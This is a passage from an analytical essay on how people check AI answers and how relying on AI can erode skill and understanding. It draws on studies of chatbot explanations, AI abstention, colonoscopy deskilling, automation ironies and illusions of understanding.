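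Sources alone gave the best results partly because Theta was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of the questions right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. If they accepted every answer, they would get 90% right.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were generally accurate.

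Some explanations contained contradictions. For example, one of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out contradictions to users. This would help with carelessly wrong answers, but a well-written false answer may contain no contradiction.

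Neither sources nor contradictions increased the rejection of wrong answers as much as payment and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third study.

### Buttons, silence and thinking first

A warning label may do little by itself. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before going on, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest had neither an icon nor a button. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked.

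Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button made people better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. People who chose to click may also have had doubts already.

A developer can instead have the system decline to answer some questions, so that people have fewer answers to evaluate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the answers they do get. They analysed the decisions of 455 people on eight personal finance problems. People chose an option for each problem and could change it after seeing the AI's advice. One group got advice on every problem. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, then withheld its advice on two randomly chosen problems.

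On the last two problems, where everyone got advice, people who considered themselves experts switched to the AI's recommendation 53.3% of the time if it had sometimes abstained earlier and 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else switched 68.1% of the time if it had abstained and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. This second group made up about three-quarters of the participants, so the two differences nearly cancel out across the whole sample.

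All the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether withholding advice helps people catch errors. On the two problems where the first group got no advice, the other group's AI always recommended a particular good option, even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. Self-described experts may have trusted that AI less because of this pointless disagreement rather than because it always gave advice.

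"To Trust or to Think" (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested ways to make people think before they see an AI's answer. In the study, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. In some versions, they had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These versions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction could therefore reject the most effective one.

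Forcing everyone to think first takes time, so the checking rule applies to it too. A 30-second delay is worthwhile for someone checking a diagnosis, but it would not be for someone asking a reliable system how to spell a word.

### When a few people check for many

A check that isn't worth making for one reader may be worth making once for everyone. Suppose an answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost each person who believed it $50. A $20 check that finds 80% of errors would save an average of 20 cents for one reader, or $200 for 1,000 readers. If the check also leads to 5% of right answers being withdrawn, at a cost of $1 per reader, that adds about $50 for 1,000 readers. The total cost is then about $70, which is still less than the $200 saved.

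*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a related point about scientific papers. An author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it, so making it slightly easier to check saves work for each of those readers. For example, if an author gives the page number for each quotation, readers don't have to search for the passage.

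One person's check can help others only if they all receive the same thing. Chatbots word their answers differently for each user and sometimes change the content, so finding one answer correct doesn't show that the next one is. Checks are easier to share when they cover something fixed, such as a citation, a dataset or a saved, dated answer.

Readers also need to know what the checker examined. An office in New York's court system approves AI tools for judges and staff. Williams explains that approval means a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A judge who takes approval as a sign of accuracy is assuming a check that it doesn't include.

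Lumbroso proposes recording, for every important decision, what would have changed it, in a form a third party can test. He also follows a convention that a report of finished work must list what its author did not verify. For a legal citation, a record might note that the checker read pages 1128–29 and would have rejected the claim if the passage had come from a dissent, but did not check whether a later decision overruled the case. Another lawyer can test that record or continue from it, which she can't do with a ticked box.

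Someone also has to do the checking. Suppose ten people use the same document, each has a 30% chance of checking it, and each check finds an existing error 80% of the time. The chance that at least one of them finds the error is about 94%. If each person assumes that the others have checked, and the chance of checking drops to 2%, that figure falls to about 15%. Finding the error helps the others only if the person who found it reports it and the correction reaches people who have already used the document.

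Williams objects to leaving the checking to whoever uses the tool. In New York, official guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, although they have little time or expertise to spare. He wants computing researchers to build shared tests and measures of error that courts and lawyers can use instead.

People who rely on the same check also share its mistakes, so a second group should recheck a random sample of what the first group approved. If the second group uses a different method and finds no errors in a sample of 300, it can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of all the approved items contain errors its method would find.

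## What is lost when people stop checking: skill and understanding

Checking a sample only works if someone can still spot the errors in it. The accountancy firm has good reason to stop checking every one of its 20,000 tax returns, but after a few years its accountants may be out of practice. Suppose the AI system's error rate then rises to 2%, high enough to make checking every return worthwhile again. A sample of 600 returns would contain about 12 errors. An accountant who still catches 80% of errors would find nearly ten, but if her skill has fallen by half, she would find about five. If the firm still assumes she catches 80%, it will estimate the error rate at 1% and go on skipping the full checks.

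The risk of losing skill is greatest when outputs are nearly always right, because people then have the least reason to check and get the least practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable even though the decisions together weaken the skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how operators lose skill in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over on the rare occasions when it fails. The operator therefore gets no practice at running the process before having to take over.

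An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again.

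Monitoring an automated system is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Engineers installed the system because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator may also have no basis for judging a particular decision.

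Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she also recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. She reports a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have those skills.

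Her paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Reading court decisions also differs from controlling a chemical process. Experiments are needed to test whether people who use AI lose skills in the same way.

### Four weeks of judging news with a chatbot

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a precise measure of deskilling. In words, it is

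λₜ = (quality of people's unaided decisions at time *t* after repeated help) − (quality of their unaided decisions at time *t* if they had never had help).

If λₜ is negative, the help has made people worse at deciding alone. Nobody can observe the same people both with and without a history of help, so researchers need a comparable group that never had help.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged new items without it. The researchers removed the six of their 55 items that the system misjudged, so the study tests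 what happens when the AI is nearly always right.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, with the chatbot against just before it | +21.3 |
| New items judged just after using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 |
| Items judged before using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 (not statistically significant) |

News reports repeat the figure of a 15.3-point fall. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from before the study started, but the baseline was people's performance just after their first session with the chatbot. The last row measures lasting skill better, because people made those judgments two weeks after they last used the chatbot. The result in that row is compatible with anything from a 15-point loss to a gain of about two points.

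Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence or fatigue within a session may explain part of the steeper fall. People may also have become bored by the third session, or the last set of fakes may have been harder. The researchers had no group that did the same task without AI, so they can't rule out these causes or estimate λₜ.

Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes, while accuracy on real items stayed about the same. People seem to have become worse at telling fakes from real items, because if they had simply become more willing to call items real, their accuracy on the real ones would have risen.

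The researchers also sorted people into five types based on their comments, including "Dependency Developers", who came to accept the AI's guidance passively. These types are not very reliable evidence, because the researchers use one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" to illustrate both this type and another, "Growing Skeptics".

The clearest result is that after three sessions with an accurate and persuasive chatbot, people were no better at judging news on their own.

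### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence from working professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for marking suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors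 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The two clinics that had found the most adenomas beforehand also had the largest falls in detection, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

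The examinations done with AI provide another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points. If only unaided skill had changed, the examinations with AI should have found more adenomas than before. A change in the patients would explain low rates in both groups, but so would deskilling if doctors also looked less carefully when the AI was on.

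*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections, including that adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, a result the paper considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I find this objection weak because adenomas per examination fell by 20%, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but these were too rare for the comparison to mean much.

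A trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

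| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. The Polish estimate, 31% lower odds, lies outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

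Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced ones had over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill.

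A three-year study of 53 endoscopists also gave reassuring results. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. But gains from three years of experience could again hide some loss of skill. None of the three studies had a group of doctors who never used AI, so none can measure λₜ.

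### Help that preserves practice

In a randomised experiment reported in "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or only their usual materials. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints did about as well as that group.

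This result shows that people failed to acquire a skill, not that they lost one they already had, but the cause is clearer than in the other studies. It also fits earlier work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) summarizes that work and finds that AI help that withholds answers can prevent losses but had not yet led people to do better than those without AI.

Results can be better when the AI's purpose is to teach. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had Harvard physics students take one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, in random order. The students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. But the study compared the tutor with a class, so it doesn't show what happens when people use AI to get their work done.

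How much people reason for themselves while they have help may matter more than how often they ask for it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later performance was more closely associated with how much they had kept reasoning independently than with how often they had asked. People chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

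In the MIT study, people were better at detecting fakes after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, but slightly worse during those conversations. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not assign the questions at random and tested about twenty conversational strategies, so one or two could appear to work by chance.

This matters most for trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and finds that beginners detect more adenomas with AI. Its priority for future research is how well they perform without AI after training with it.

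### Having a true answer without understanding it

A person can be skilled at a task without understanding much about it, or understand it well without being skilled. An endoscopist may be excellent at spotting adenomas but know little about why some of them become cancer, while a retired endoscopist may still understand the biology but no longer be good at spotting them. Practice can restore the retired doctor's skill, but it won't teach the other doctor the biology.

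Understanding also differs from having a true belief. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a child whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child knows the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills, another philosopher, describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and working out what would follow if the facts were different.

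The woman who asked a chatbot about paracetamol got a true answer. If she had understood that too much of the drug damages the liver, and that a small body can cope with less of it, she might have thought to mention her father's weight. Plato's Thamus similarly worried that people who learn from books would lack understanding.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett applied this worry to science in "Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research" (2024). They warn that scientists who use AI may produce more while understanding less, and they describe three illusions:

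- *Explanatory depth.* Scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do. For example, a biologist whose program predicts a protein's shape may feel that she knows why the protein folds that way.
- *Exploratory breadth.* Scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- *Objectivity.* Scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or includes all of them, when it reflects the data and choices of the people who made it.

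Their article is a warning based on earlier research, not an experiment on scientists who use AI. Some evidence from research on internet searching supports it. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated their ability to explain unrelated things more highly than people who had not searched rated theirs. The searchers seemed to mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

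One objection is that AI adds to an old problem, since experts have always relied on results they did not grasp, as Hardwig's physicists did. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) go further in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, arguing that scientists' understanding is rarely if ever complete and that they usually overestimate it. They add that precise models make this worse, because a model that predicts well seems to explain what it predicts.

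The objection refutes the claim that scientists must understand everything they use, but not Messeri and Crockett's claim that people misjudge how much they understand. A physicist who knows that she can't follow a colleague's statistics has no illusion about her own understanding, and she knows whom to ask. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on Shiffrin and colleagues, accepts that some illusions are inevitable but argues that people can avoid others by thinking for themselves.

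Relying on a colleague who understands a result also differs from relying on a result that nobody understands. If a chatbot's proof turns out to have a gap, nobody may be able to say which other results depend on the faulty step. This problem is not unique to AI, since nobody can follow all of the computer's part of the four-colour proof either. It also shrinks if someone later studies the result and explains it to others.

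### Whether a lost skill matters if the tool is always there

Few people can now work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off, because calculators are cheap, accurate and always available. One can make the same argument about AI. Losing a skill does no harm if the tool does the job better and remains available, and people can use the time saved to learn something else.

The reply is stronger than it looks, because AI may be worth having even if it is often unavailable. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points, as in the trials, and lowers doctors' unaided rate by six points, as in Poland. If the system is down for 1% of 10,000 examinations, doctors find adenomas in about 800 more patients when it works, and in six fewer when it doesn't, than if they had never used AI. They would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the AI was running for more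 than about 43% of examinations.

That calculation assumes doctors do better with AI than they did before they had it. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before. If deskilling caused that difference, patients would be worse off even if the AI never broke down. A doctor's own skill matters while the tool is running because she still has to find what it misses.

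Outages are also much worse for some tasks than others. A tax return can usually wait until the system is back, but an aircraft has to keep flying. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude. Bainbridge described this situation, although the pilots may have lacked the skill from the start rather than lost it.

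New conditions cause a different problem, because the tool still works but gives wrong answers. If a tax law changes and the system keeps applying the old one, its answers may be fluent and show no sign of the error. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because otherwise they can compensate for a fault until it is too late to correct. To catch the outdated answer, someone has to know what the rule was for and recognise that the system no longer handles the client's kind of case well, which takes understanding more than speed or practice.

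The reply is weakest when people need to judge the tool itself. A hospital can check a chatbot's answers about standard doses against a reference book, but to test how well a tool reads scans or makes legal judgments, it needs answers from people who can do those tasks well unaided. Calculators also need people who can test them, but a few specialists can do this for everyone because arithmetic doesn't change from one user to the next.

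Some people, though not everyone, have to keep the skill, and they need real practice to do so. The accountancy firm could have its accountants prepare 400 of the 20,000 returns by hand, without seeing the AI's versions, and then compare the two. At $100 a return, this would cost $40,000, compared with $450,000 for checking everything. Every disagreement would reveal a mistake by the accountant or the AI, so the firm would learn about both error rates. New recruits would have to prepare many more returns by hand because they would still be learning the skill.
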